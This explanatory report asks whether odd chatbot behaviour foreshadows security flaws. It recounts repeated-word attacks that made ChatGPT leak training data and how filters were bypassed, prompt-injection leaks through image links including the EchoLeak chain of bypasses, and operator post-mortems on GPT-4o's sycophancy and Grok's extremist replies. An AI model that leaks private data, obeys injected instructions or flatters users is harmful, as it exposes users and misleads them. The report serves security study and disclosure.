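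This search provided the missing way to check whether the odd replies were copied text, but it missed about half of the copies. When the researchers looked up 494 outputs by hand, they found 150 somewhere on the internet, but only 70 were in their own collection.

The team extracted more than 10,000 different passages with $200 of queries. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters. Others included whole poems, pieces of code and a real person's email signature. The team checked 15,000 outputs and found personal information from the training data, such as phone numbers and addresses, in 16.9% of them. They estimated that they could recover about a gigabyte of text with a larger budget, assuming ChatGPT kept producing new passages at roughly the rate of a smaller open model.

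The team told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90 days.

### Why ordinary use and ordinary tests missed it

OpenAI had said 100 million people used ChatGPT every week. The researchers thought people had probably spent more than a billion hours using it, and as far as they could tell, nobody had noticed that it could leak training data so often.

Standard tests, which prompt a model with snippets of random text, had also been reassuring. When Nasr and colleagues prompted ChatGPT this way, only 0.02% of its output belonged to copied passages, less than for any other model they tested, including some that were probably far smaller. Divergence raised the rate about 150-fold.

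They also gave ChatGPT the opening of passages that it had already leaked, and it continued them correctly only 3.5% of the time. A related OpenAI model without the chat training did so 75% of the time. The chat training had apparently taught ChatGPT not to recite the text but had not removed it from the model, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have concluded that it had memorised little.

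### Earlier sightings of the same oddity

But people had noticed the strange behaviour before July. On 26 May, BGR's *This bizarre trick broke ChatGPT’s computer brain* (2023) reported that a Reddit user had asked ChatGPT to repeat a single letter and got what looked like an advertisement from a French bulldog breeder. Reporters at the site Futurism tried several letters and got song chords and religious references. BGR's reporter tried it and saw nothing unusual. The article treated the replies as an amusing glitch, and one user guessed that the model had instructions to avoid repeating itself.

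The advertisement may well have been leaked training data, but the article mentions no attempt to check whether the model had instead generated a new one in the same style.

In April 2023, security engineers at Dropbox found that long runs of repeated characters could make OpenAI's models disregard an application's instructions. *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023), published on 19 July, described models that ignored the question or answered a different one, and identified this as a kind of prompt injection. The engineers reported it to OpenAI, but they took the strange answers for *hallucinations*, meaning text the model had made up, and did not connect them with training data.

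In early August, several more researchers independently found the repeated-word behaviour. Nasr and colleagues report that these researchers also did not realise that some of the output was training data.

So at least three groups saw the anomaly and missed the leak. The strange text was sometimes the leaked data, but recognising it required searching through terabytes of other text. Nasr's team had already worked with such collections because they studied memorisation. A company that wants to learn from odd outputs may therefore gain more from checking them better than from collecting more.

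### OpenAI's filter and the way around it

By the time the paper came out, OpenAI had begun to block the most obvious form of the exploit. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused when the outlet tried to reproduce the result.

The filter looked for repetitions of a single token, the form the paper had emphasised. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how Dropbox got past it in January 2024 by repeating phrases of more than one token. GPT-3.5 responded with text from the manual of a software tool, and GPT-4 with part of the Book of Genesis. Nasr's team had believed their attack worked on only one commercial model.

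These examples are much weaker than the original 10,000. The longest matching stretch in the GPT-3.5 reply was 43 tokens, short of the 50 that Nasr's team required. The Bible is also so widely available that a model can quote it without revealing anything private. But OpenAI knows what its models trained on, and it confirmed that both results were training data extraction. Dropbox reported them on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI had extended its filter to cover repeated phrases.

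Nasr's team had predicted something like this. They distinguished the exploit (the repeated word) from the vulnerability (the model had memorised a great deal of text, and users could push it out of its chat behaviour). A filter on repeated words is quick to build and stops people from copying the published attack, but the model still has the memorised text, and an exploit that looks completely different might extract it.

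Fixing the vulnerability is much harder. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so one remedy is to remove duplicate documents from the training data. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia, a family of open models, trained with and without this step, and found that it reduced the total amount of extractable text only slightly.

### Why repetition derails a model

When they published, Nasr and colleagues could only guess at the cause. Developers train models on many documents joined end to end, with a special marker between them, so a model learns to ignore everything before the marker. The researchers suggested that a long run of one word might have a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, they found that internal activity on a repeated token came to resemble activity at the start of a text.

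Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out the mechanism in more detail. It involves *attention*, the operation by which a model combines information from different tokens. For each token, an attention step takes a weighted average over that token and all earlier ones:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Each v is a list of numbers computed from one token. The weights a are positive and always add up to 1, even if no earlier token is relevant. Models therefore put much of the weight on the first token, which contributes little to the result. Researchers call that token an *attention sink*, and models seem to need one to write fluently.

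To use the first token in this way, the model has to identify it, which Yona and colleagues found it does in two stages. First, the initial attention layer marks the token by giving it a distinctive output. The first token has nothing before it, so its average contains only itself and the output is v₁, while the average for later tokens is normally a mixture. Then, in a later layer, a single neuron responds to the mark by adding very large numbers to the token's internal representation, and those numbers attract attention in the layers that follow.

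A long run of identical tokens breaks this test. If every token has the same v, then

a₁v + a₂v + … + aₙv = v,

whatever the weights are, because they add up to 1. The hundredth copy of a word therefore looks like a first token. Other text before the run makes a difference, but a shrinking one. If all tokens had equal weight, ten words of instructions followed by 500 copies of a token would supply only 10/510 of the average, or about 2%. Yona and colleagues proved that this influence disappears as the run gets longer, and in Llama 2 the effect was already clear after 500 copies.

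The neuron then also reacts to the copies, which creates hundreds of false sinks. Attention that should go to other parts of the text goes to them instead, and the model stops carrying out its task. To check that the neuron was responsible, the researchers switched it off in Llama 2, and the very large numbers shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones. The researchers found similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

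The explanation fits the finding by Nasr's team that they could make ChatGPT diverge only with single-token words. A two-token word alternates between two values of v, so the average is a mixture that doesn't look like a first token. The explanation fits Dropbox's success with longer phrases less well. However, Yona and colleagues used the mechanism to design an attack that creates false sinks without repeating any token, so it would get past a filter for repetition. Something similar might explain Dropbox's results, but outsiders can't inspect GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to check.

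They also designed a correction for the mechanism itself. It stopped both kinds of attack in open models and left performance on other tasks intact.

| Response | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first filter, 2023 | Repeated single tokens | Repeated phrases, other routes, memorised text |
| OpenAI's wider filter, January 2024 | Repeated phrases too | Other routes, memorised text |
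| Google DeepMind's correction, 2025 | Divergence caused by false sinks | Memorised text |

Even the correction deals with only half of the vulnerability, because attention sinks explain why the model diverges but not why it then recites training data such as a stranger's email signature. LLaMA 7B diverged in the same way as ChatGPT, but Nasr and colleagues found that this didn't make it leak training data, even though other tests showed that it had memorised some. A developer who investigated the divergence in that model would have found an interesting mechanism but no exploit.

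### Pictures that load from links

Another leak recurred in chatbots for years, and it began with a feature that worked as intended. Many chatbots can show pictures in their replies. The user's browser requests each picture from a web address in the reply, and that address can include extra text. An attacker's hidden instructions can lead the chatbot to add private text to the address of a picture on the attacker's server. The browser then sends that text to the attacker when it tries to load the picture, even if the user doesn't click on anything.

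Roman Samoilenko found this problem in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, found it independently a few days later, according to *ChatGPT Plugins*. In April, Willison (2023) described Samoilenko's version, in which the attacker had to trick someone into pasting the hidden instructions into the chat. ChatGPT's plugins, add-ons that could fetch web pages, made the attack easier because the attacker could put the instructions on a page for ChatGPT to fetch.

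Rehberger reported the problem to several companies, and their first responses varied widely.

| Product | Reported | First response | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | Acknowledged the problem | 15 June 2023 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 9 April 2023 | Called it a feature and planned no change | December 2023, in part |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 July 2023 | Confirmed it after six days | 26 July 2023 |

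The repairs, described in four Embrace The Red posts, also differed. *Bing Chat* reports that Microsoft limited pictures to a few trusted websites. *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* reports that Anthropic made the user click before a picture would load. *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI classed the report as "won't fix". OpenAI waited eight months before adding a check on each picture's address. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* found that small amounts of data could still get through and that the iPhone app did not yet have the check.

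OpenAI was correct that loading pictures was a feature. Every picture loaded as it should, so users would have had nothing odd to report, and this history therefore offers little support for watching anomalies. The flaw resembles a permissions setting that is far too open. Like the old coding mistake in FFmpeg, it became more dangerous as the software around it changed. A chatbot that can read web pages and email has more data to leak and gives attackers more places to leave instructions.

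### EchoLeak

The same kind of leak appeared in other products. Willison (2024) describes one in GitHub Copilot Chat and lists earlier cases in Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and chats, had a related flaw that year. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024) describes a multi-step attack in which a shared document took control of the assistant and made it search for more emails. The data leaked only if the user clicked a link.

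Researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak, a flaw in the same product that attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer the employee's question, it could send private data to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, that Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May and that the researchers published on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft also said that no customers had been affected.

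By this time Microsoft had several defences against such leaks. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the team got past each one. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the ones in the email. Another program removed links to outside websites but missed some ways of writing them. The browser would load pictures only from approved websites, much like the Bing Chat repair of 2023, but one of those websites belonged to a Microsoft service that would pass a request on to an outside server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) also treats the exploit as a chain of bypasses.

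EchoLeak relied on new bugs, but the assistant had the same underlying design as ChatGPT had in 2023. Repairing the incomplete link removal and the permissive Microsoft service would not have protected ChatGPT then. In both cases, an assistant could see private data, read text from strangers and send requests to the outside world. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak "an extended variant" of attacks that people had already seen in a dozen products. This is compatible with Ravia's description of it as a first, which rests mainly on the victim not having to direct the assistant to a malicious page or file.

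The earlier leaks and EchoLeak had a shared cause, in the sense used for precursors. Removing any one of the three ingredients, such as the ability to load external images, would have prevented them all. Microsoft had tried to do this, so Aim Labs had to exploit several new bugs as well as the old design.

The shared design also made later leaks fairly easy to anticipate. In January 2026, Red Hot Cyber's *OpenAI API Logs Vulnerability Exposed* (2026) reported that the page where developers review conversations with their own chatbots could leak data by loading pictures. Even if the chatbot had blocked the malicious reply, the leak happened when a developer opened the log. PromptArmor, which found the problem, says OpenAI confirmed it after the findings appeared. That was almost three years after OpenAI's first report about pictures in ChatGPT. Companies still disagreed about whether such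 leaks were flaws. Willison quotes a report that Google classed a data leak in its coding tool Antigravity as intended behaviour, although Google also listed such leaks among known issues it was working to fix.

In all these cases, the early sign was a known vulnerability in a similar product. That is much stronger evidence than an odd reply, which is consistent with the Chromium study, where earlier security bugs predicted vulnerable files much better than ordinary bugs did. But the list of affected products includes only those where someone found a leak. Without knowing how many similar products researchers tested and found safe, we can't tell how reliable the prediction would have been.

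### Exploits that did not begin with an anomaly

The team that found EchoLeak, a serious exploit, used a method that did not depend on odd outputs. In Ravia's account, they set out to extract data from Copilot and looked for ways around its defences. Published accounts tend to leave out false starts, so an odd reply may still have played some part.

Aim Labs did build on partial successes, with each version of the attack weaker than the next. The team first found a way to show the user a link that would leak data if clicked. They then replaced the link with a picture, which needed no click, but their first route past the list of approved websites required the user to accept an invitation. Another route avoided that step too. Automated tests of language models have produced little evidence that partial successes lead to full ones, perhaps because a fuzzer's only feedback is that one score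 was higher than another. Aim Labs knew which defence had stopped each version and could work on that defence alone.

The attack by Yona and colleagues came only indirectly from an odd output. They designed it by reasoning about attention sinks, and no user had complained about the inputs it uses. But they would have had no reason to study attention sinks in this way if ChatGPT had not first malfunctioned on repeated words. An anomaly can lead to an exploit that looks nothing like it, but only after someone has understood the cause.

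### Oddities that led nowhere

A collection of discovery histories always makes anomalies look more predictive than they are, because people choose which histories to write after they know the outcome. Researchers can publish a paper when they trace a strange reply to a leak of personal data, but they usually have no reason to report a strange reply that turns out to mean nothing.

Suppose, for example, that people investigate 1,000 oddities and five lead to exploits, a rate of 0.5%. If they publish all five but only 20 of the 995 that led nowhere, 20% of the published oddities will have led to exploits, which is 40 times the true rate.

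Some oddities become public without any exploit, usually because they are funny or mysterious. In 2025 people asked ChatGPT's voice mode to read long strings of repeated letters and shared the eerie noises it made. The Daily Dot covered the trend as entertainment. In another case, ChatGPT ended any conversation that contained certain people's names, including David Mayer and two law professors. 404 Media counted five threads about it on Reddit's conspiracy forum. Glitch tokens became famous for causing bizarre replies well before anyone tested whether they weakened refusals.

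Even a reliable, widespread anomaly may have no known use for an attacker. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a word up to 30 times and measured how likely a model was to predict it again in a new sentence immediately after. The probability rose at first, as expected, then usually fell as more copies were added. The average drop from the peak ranged from 14% to 73% across models. The drop appeared in all 13 open models tested, and tests in four other languages showed the same pattern. Wang does not claim that attention sinks are the cause. The finding matters to researchers who use such predictions to study what models know, but Wang does not link it to an exploit.

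Hindsight also distorts these histories. After Nasr's team had published, Breitenbach and Wood concluded that the strange answers Dropbox had seen in 2023 were probably the same phenomenon. They may be right, but they already knew what to look for. BGR's readers in May 2023 had no reason to see more in an advertisement for puppies than in thousands of other strange replies.

Histories that start from exploits can at best estimate something like recall, the share of exploits that were preceded by an anomaly. Because they omit anomalies that never led to an exploit, they can't be used to estimate precision, the share of anomalies that do lead to one. Precision is what a company most needs to know when deciding whether to investigate odd replies. Measuring it would require recording anomalies as they occur and following them up before knowing which ones matter.

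The public record is also incomplete in the opposite direction, because it omits cases where a company investigates an odd reply, finds a flaw and repairs it without publishing what happened.

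## What operators' post-mortems say about odd behaviour in deployed models

When an AI product misbehaves in public, its operator sometimes publishes a *post-mortem*, an account of what went wrong and how engineers found the cause. Because these accounts start from the anomaly, they include oddities that were no use to an attacker. Discovery histories tend to leave those out. Most of the oddities came from ordinary faults. In the few cases that pointed to a security flaw, users usually saw coherent text from the wrong place.

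### Strangers' chat titles

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI shut ChatGPT down after reports that some users could see the titles of other people's conversations, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT's March 20 Outage*. OpenAI later found that the same bug might have exposed payment details, including names, addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who had been active during a nine-hour window. It believed that very few people's details had reached a stranger. That could happen only if a subscriber opened a confirmation email meant for someone else or a particular account page that had picked up the wrong data.

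The fault was in how ChatGPT's servers retrieve user information, not in the language model. The servers keep copies of this information in Redis, a fast temporary store, and share a pool of connections to it. Each connection returns answers in the order it receives requests. If a server cancels a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stays on the connection and the next request collects it instead. Usually that answer is the wrong type of data, so the server reports an error and the user has to try again. Occasionally it is the right type, and the user sees someone else's information. At 1 a.m. that Monday, OpenAI had changed its server in a way that caused many more cancellations than usual.

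Of all the published cases, this one is closest to the crash analogy. A single mistake caused many harmless errors and a few leaks, and only chance determined which a user got. OpenAI thought that some leaks might have happened before 20 March, when cancellations were rarer. If so, a few ordinary-looking server errors before that date were probably early signs of the flaw. Those errors would have been much harder to recognise as a problem than a chat title the user never wrote. A busy website produces errors for many reasons, and an engineer would have had to trace one of these to its cause to find the flaw.

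### Gibberish and stray characters

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT users posted screenshots of nonsensical answers, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) shows that the company identified the problem seven minutes after announcing an investigation and declared the service normal about seven and a half hours after the announcement. Gizmodo put the end of the problem nine hours later than OpenAI did. An update meant to improve the service had introduced a bug in the *kernels*, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips. The kernels gave wrong results on some arrangements of chips, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers for its tokens and produced words that made no sense.

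The nonsense in this case came from a software malfunction, although random sampling can also produce nonsense when the software works correctly. OpenAI reported no security flaw, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone could control the arithmetic errors or use them to reach private data.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a slower investigation. In early August 2025, users began to complain that its Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its engineers eventually found three bugs:

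- From 5 August, the system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the system shared out its traffic. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, after 30 days.
- From 25 August, a configuration mistake occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September, after eight days.
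- From 26 August, new code for choosing tokens sometimes dropped the likeliest token from consideration. Anthropic reversed this on 4 September for one model, and on 12 September for another after more complaints.

The stray characters were the strangest symptom, and Anthropic fixed the bug behind them fastest. Their strangeness may have helped, but this bug also appeared shortly before the investigation began, while the first bug had gone unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

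The token-dropping bug dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. Some calculations used more precise numbers than others, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

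The December 2024 anomaly was therefore a useful warning about that part of the software, eight months before the larger failure. But that failure was a loss of quality, and Anthropic reported no security flaw behind any of the three bugs.

Anthropic's usual tests had missed all of the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, making it harder to reproduce the problems users saw. The company's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it marked the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

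Operators don't always explain publicly why a model produced gibberish. In August 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceXAI), received strings of unrelated words. One user who asked for a PDF got several paragraphs that mentioned planets and cheese. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) quotes the company as calling the problem a "rare temporary generation glitch". The company advised users to start a new chat, although some said this did not help, and its status page showed no incident. The output looks like ChatGPT's gibberish in 2024, but without a published explanation, nobody outside the company can say whether the two had a common cause.

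### A forgetful coding assistant

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes. In one of them, on 4 March, the company deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.

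The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the reasons for each edit are available later. To save money, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less of that record. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because it prevented the system from reusing stored text.

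Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also made the bug harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later had Claude Opus 4.7 review the same code with enough context, the model found the bug, while the earlier Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had found no problem in weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction after four days. It found the drop by *ablation*, which means removing one line of the instructions at a time and measuring what changes.

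Users had good evidence of their own. Stella Laurenzo, an outside engineer, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away than to study it first. InfoQ (2026) reports that these symptoms closely matched Anthropic's explanation, although the post-mortem did not confirm every claim.

The caching bug in Claude Code resembles ChatGPT's in March 2023 in that both mishandled text stored for reuse, but Claude Code lost the user's own material, while ChatGPT showed users' material to other users. A security engineer would learn more from asking whose data was involved than from asking how strangely the product behaved.

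### Side effects of training rewards

Two of OpenAI's post-mortems describe problems in the model itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model *sycophantic*, or far too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday, two days after the release. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began to restore the old version on Monday.

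Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", though others were more concerned about its tone and style. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

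OpenAI concluded that it should have given the testers' doubts more weight, and it decided to treat personality and behaviour problems as possible reasons to stop a release. This seems sensible, but one case is little evidence of how reliable such doubts are. GPT-4o had received five major updates of this kind in a year, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that later caused no trouble. The testers' unease was a mild sign of a real safety problem, since the sycophancy could harm vulnerable people without any attacker, but there was no security flaw.

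A stranger habit turned out to be much less harmful. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. When the company checked the model for verbal tics, a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the words "goblin" and "gremlin". They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company found the cause after GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious.

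At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as other replies. OpenAI compared training answers to the same tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

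The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and developers then used the model's answers as examples for further training. In March 2026, about four months after the first check, OpenAI withdrew the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already begun training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

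Attackers can't exploit a model's habit of mentioning goblins, but the investigation was still useful because it showed that a reward for one setting can change behaviour in others. In earlier experiments, the effects of narrow training on insecure code had spread in a similar way and produced much more serious misbehaviour. A developer who understands how the goblin habit spread beyond its intended setting might therefore catch a worse habit that spreads in the same way. The two habits would share a cause only in a very broad sense, which gives no reason to expect a model with a verbal tic to be less secure.

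### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. For example, a question about why business software is hard to replace could get an answer about attacks on farmers. Someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May and bypassed the company's review process, according to an explanation that xAI published the next day and VentureBeat quoted. xAI promised extra checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team and public copies of its prompts. It did not say who had made the change or exactly how.

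On this account, the odd replies revealed a security flaw that let an unauthorised person change what a chatbot told a very large audience. The model was following its instructions, so testing it alone would have found nothing wrong.

A milder incident had occurred three months earlier, in February. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, users noticed that Grok seemed to play down criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and xAI blamed that on an unapproved change to the prompt too. If both explanations are right, the same weakness, an unapproved edit that nobody stopped, caused both incidents, which makes this the best example of a precursor in any of the post-mortems. Undoing the February edit removed the symptom but evidently did not prevent the second incident.

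Grok misbehaved more seriously on 8 July, when it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July had mistakenly restored old instructions, which were live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. xAI used ablation to identify the instructions responsible, which were to not fear offending people, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok tended to repeat and reinforce whatever views it found in a thread, including hate speech.

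Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. That describes a vulnerability, because anyone who posted in a thread could influence the bot's replies there. It is related to prompt injection, although ordinary opinions in the thread could sway Grok without hidden commands. Some of the offensive replies came without any such prompting, so users' posts may not explain all of them.

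The Decoder called xAI's explanation flimsy. It pointed out that Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", and that the newest model sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering political questions. xAI published its prompts but little about its training, so outsiders cannot check whether the instructions were the only cause. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records that X was again investigating racist posts by Grok in March 2026. The new posts could have had a different cause, but they are a reason to doubt that the July repair fixed the underlying problem.

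### Which anomalies pointed to a security flaw

These post-mortems identify 12 causes, counting Anthropic's six separately. Eleven fit into four groups. The other is that Anthropic deliberately reduced Claude Code's reasoning.

| Cause | Incident | First sign | Time to a fix or shutdown | Security flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | ChatGPT, March 2023 | Strangers' chat titles | About nine hours | Yes |
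| Serving software | ChatGPT, February 2024 | Gibberish | Hours | None reported |
| Serving software | Claude, August 2025 (three bugs) | Worse answers, stray characters | 8 to 30 days for the first fixes | None reported |
| Serving software | Claude Code, March 2026 | Forgetfulness | 15 days | None reported |
| Training signals | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers' unease | About four days after release | None reported |
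| Training signals | GPT-5.1 and later models | Goblins | About four months | None reported |
| System instructions | Claude Code, April 2026 | Worse code | 4 days | None reported |
| System instructions | Grok, July 2025 | Extremist replies | 16 hours | Arguably |
| Access control | Grok, May 2025 | One topic in unrelated replies | Explanation after a day | Yes |

Two of the 12 causes were clearly security flaws, and Grok's old instructions were arguably another. That share, about a fifth, doesn't apply to anomalies in AI models generally, because companies write post-mortems about problems that thousands of people have noticed. Almost no odd replies are investigated, and the share that trace to a security flaw is probably far lower.

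In the security cases, people saw readable text. ChatGPT showed real titles from other people's chats, and Grok wrote replies that raised a subject nobody had asked about or imitated surrounding extremist posts. Readable text from the wrong source suggests a failed boundary, either between users or between people who may instruct the model and people who may not. Gibberish, foreign characters and forgetfulness suggest a calculation error, which rarely gives an attacker anything to steal.

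This pattern rests on very few cases, and there are exceptions in both directions. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT produced mostly nonsense with some training data mixed in, though the valuable part was again readable text from somewhere else. When Claude Opus 5 seemed to reveal other people's prompts in 2026, it was probably inventing them. Text that appears to belong to someone else is worth a quick check, and the operator can often do this by searching its own records.

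An absence of reported flaws is also weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic's configuration mistake sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. For a few days, it might also have made some harmful answers more likely, since a refusal can depend on the first few tokens of a reply. Anthropic's post-mortem does not report a test of this. The engineers were looking for the cause of poor answers and stopped once they had fixed it.

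Wider disclosure may add to the record. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six such incidents and a framework for tracking others, such as models acting without authorisation or evading oversight. But such incidents are already serious, and companies would still need to record small oddities too.

### Heinrich's ratio

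Factories faced the same question long before AI. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, argued in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers came to draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious ones in proportion.

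The safety engineer Fred Manuele became one of the best-known critics of this idea. He pointed out that nobody could check the ratio because Heinrich's original records had not survived. More importantly, serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Manuele cited American insurance figures showing that cheap injury claims had fallen much faster than expensive ones, which should not happen if both have the same causes.

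The ratio makes more sense for accidents of one kind. If 330 people trip on the same loose stair, luck largely determines who breaks a leg, and repairing the stair protects everyone. But suppose a chemical plant has 290 cut fingers and ten small gas leaks in a year. Preventing 200 of the cuts would greatly improve the accident figures but do nothing to prevent an explosion. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had relied on its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant's hazardous processes were safe.

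A company that counted all its chatbot's anomalies together could wrongly conclude that fewer anomalies meant a lower risk of serious failure. Removing every mention of goblins would have reduced the number of odd replies without making a leak of payment details any less likely. In the ChatGPT bug of March 2023, by contrast, the harmless server errors and the leaks had the same cause, so the ratio between them would have been informative.

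### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rates events by how close they came to disaster instead of counting them. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme dates from 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. That accident had a clear precursor eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and operators misread the water level and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve in time. Much the same sequence began at Three Mile Island when the reactor was at nearly full power.

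The programme takes what actually failed as given and calculates the probability that everything else needed for core damage would have failed too. For each route to core damage, this means multiplying the probabilities of the remaining failures, each conditional on the ones before it, and then adding up the routes:

P(core damage | event) = Σ P(remaining failures on the route | event),

where the sum runs over separate routes. The regulator calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. When a fault has lasted for some time, the regulator scores how much it raised the probability of core damage over that period.

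In an invented example, a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. Each of its two emergency generators has a one in 50 chance of failing, and there is a one in ten chance that engineers can't restore power in time. If these failures are independent, the score is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 25,000, and the storm counts as a precursor. If one generator is already out for repair, the score is one in 500, and the storm counts as a significant precursor. The plant may escape damage in either case, but an accident is 50 times as likely in the second.

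Scored this way, a goblin would rate almost zero because no plausible chain of failures leads from it to serious harm. The leftover answers on ChatGPT's connections would have rated much higher. Once a request had picked up the wrong answer, only a mismatch in data type could prevent a leak. OpenAI later added a check that the data belonged to the user who requested it. An engineer could have estimated the chance of a leak from the server's error records.

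Scores for a model's own behaviour would be much less reliable. The nuclear regulator has decades of records on how often generators and valves fail, while AI companies have little comparable data on how often refusals and classifiers fail in real use. Noticing that one generator is broken also doesn't make the other more likely to fail, but an attacker who gets past one safeguard will keep trying the next, so the chance that it fails depends on how long the attacker persists.

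## How companies triage reports of model misbehaviour

AI companies mostly rate a report by the harm the person reporting it can demonstrate, so odd behaviour with no known use to an attacker usually gets no rating. The nuclear regulator instead rates an event by how much else would have had to go wrong to cause a disaster.

### Microsoft's severity table

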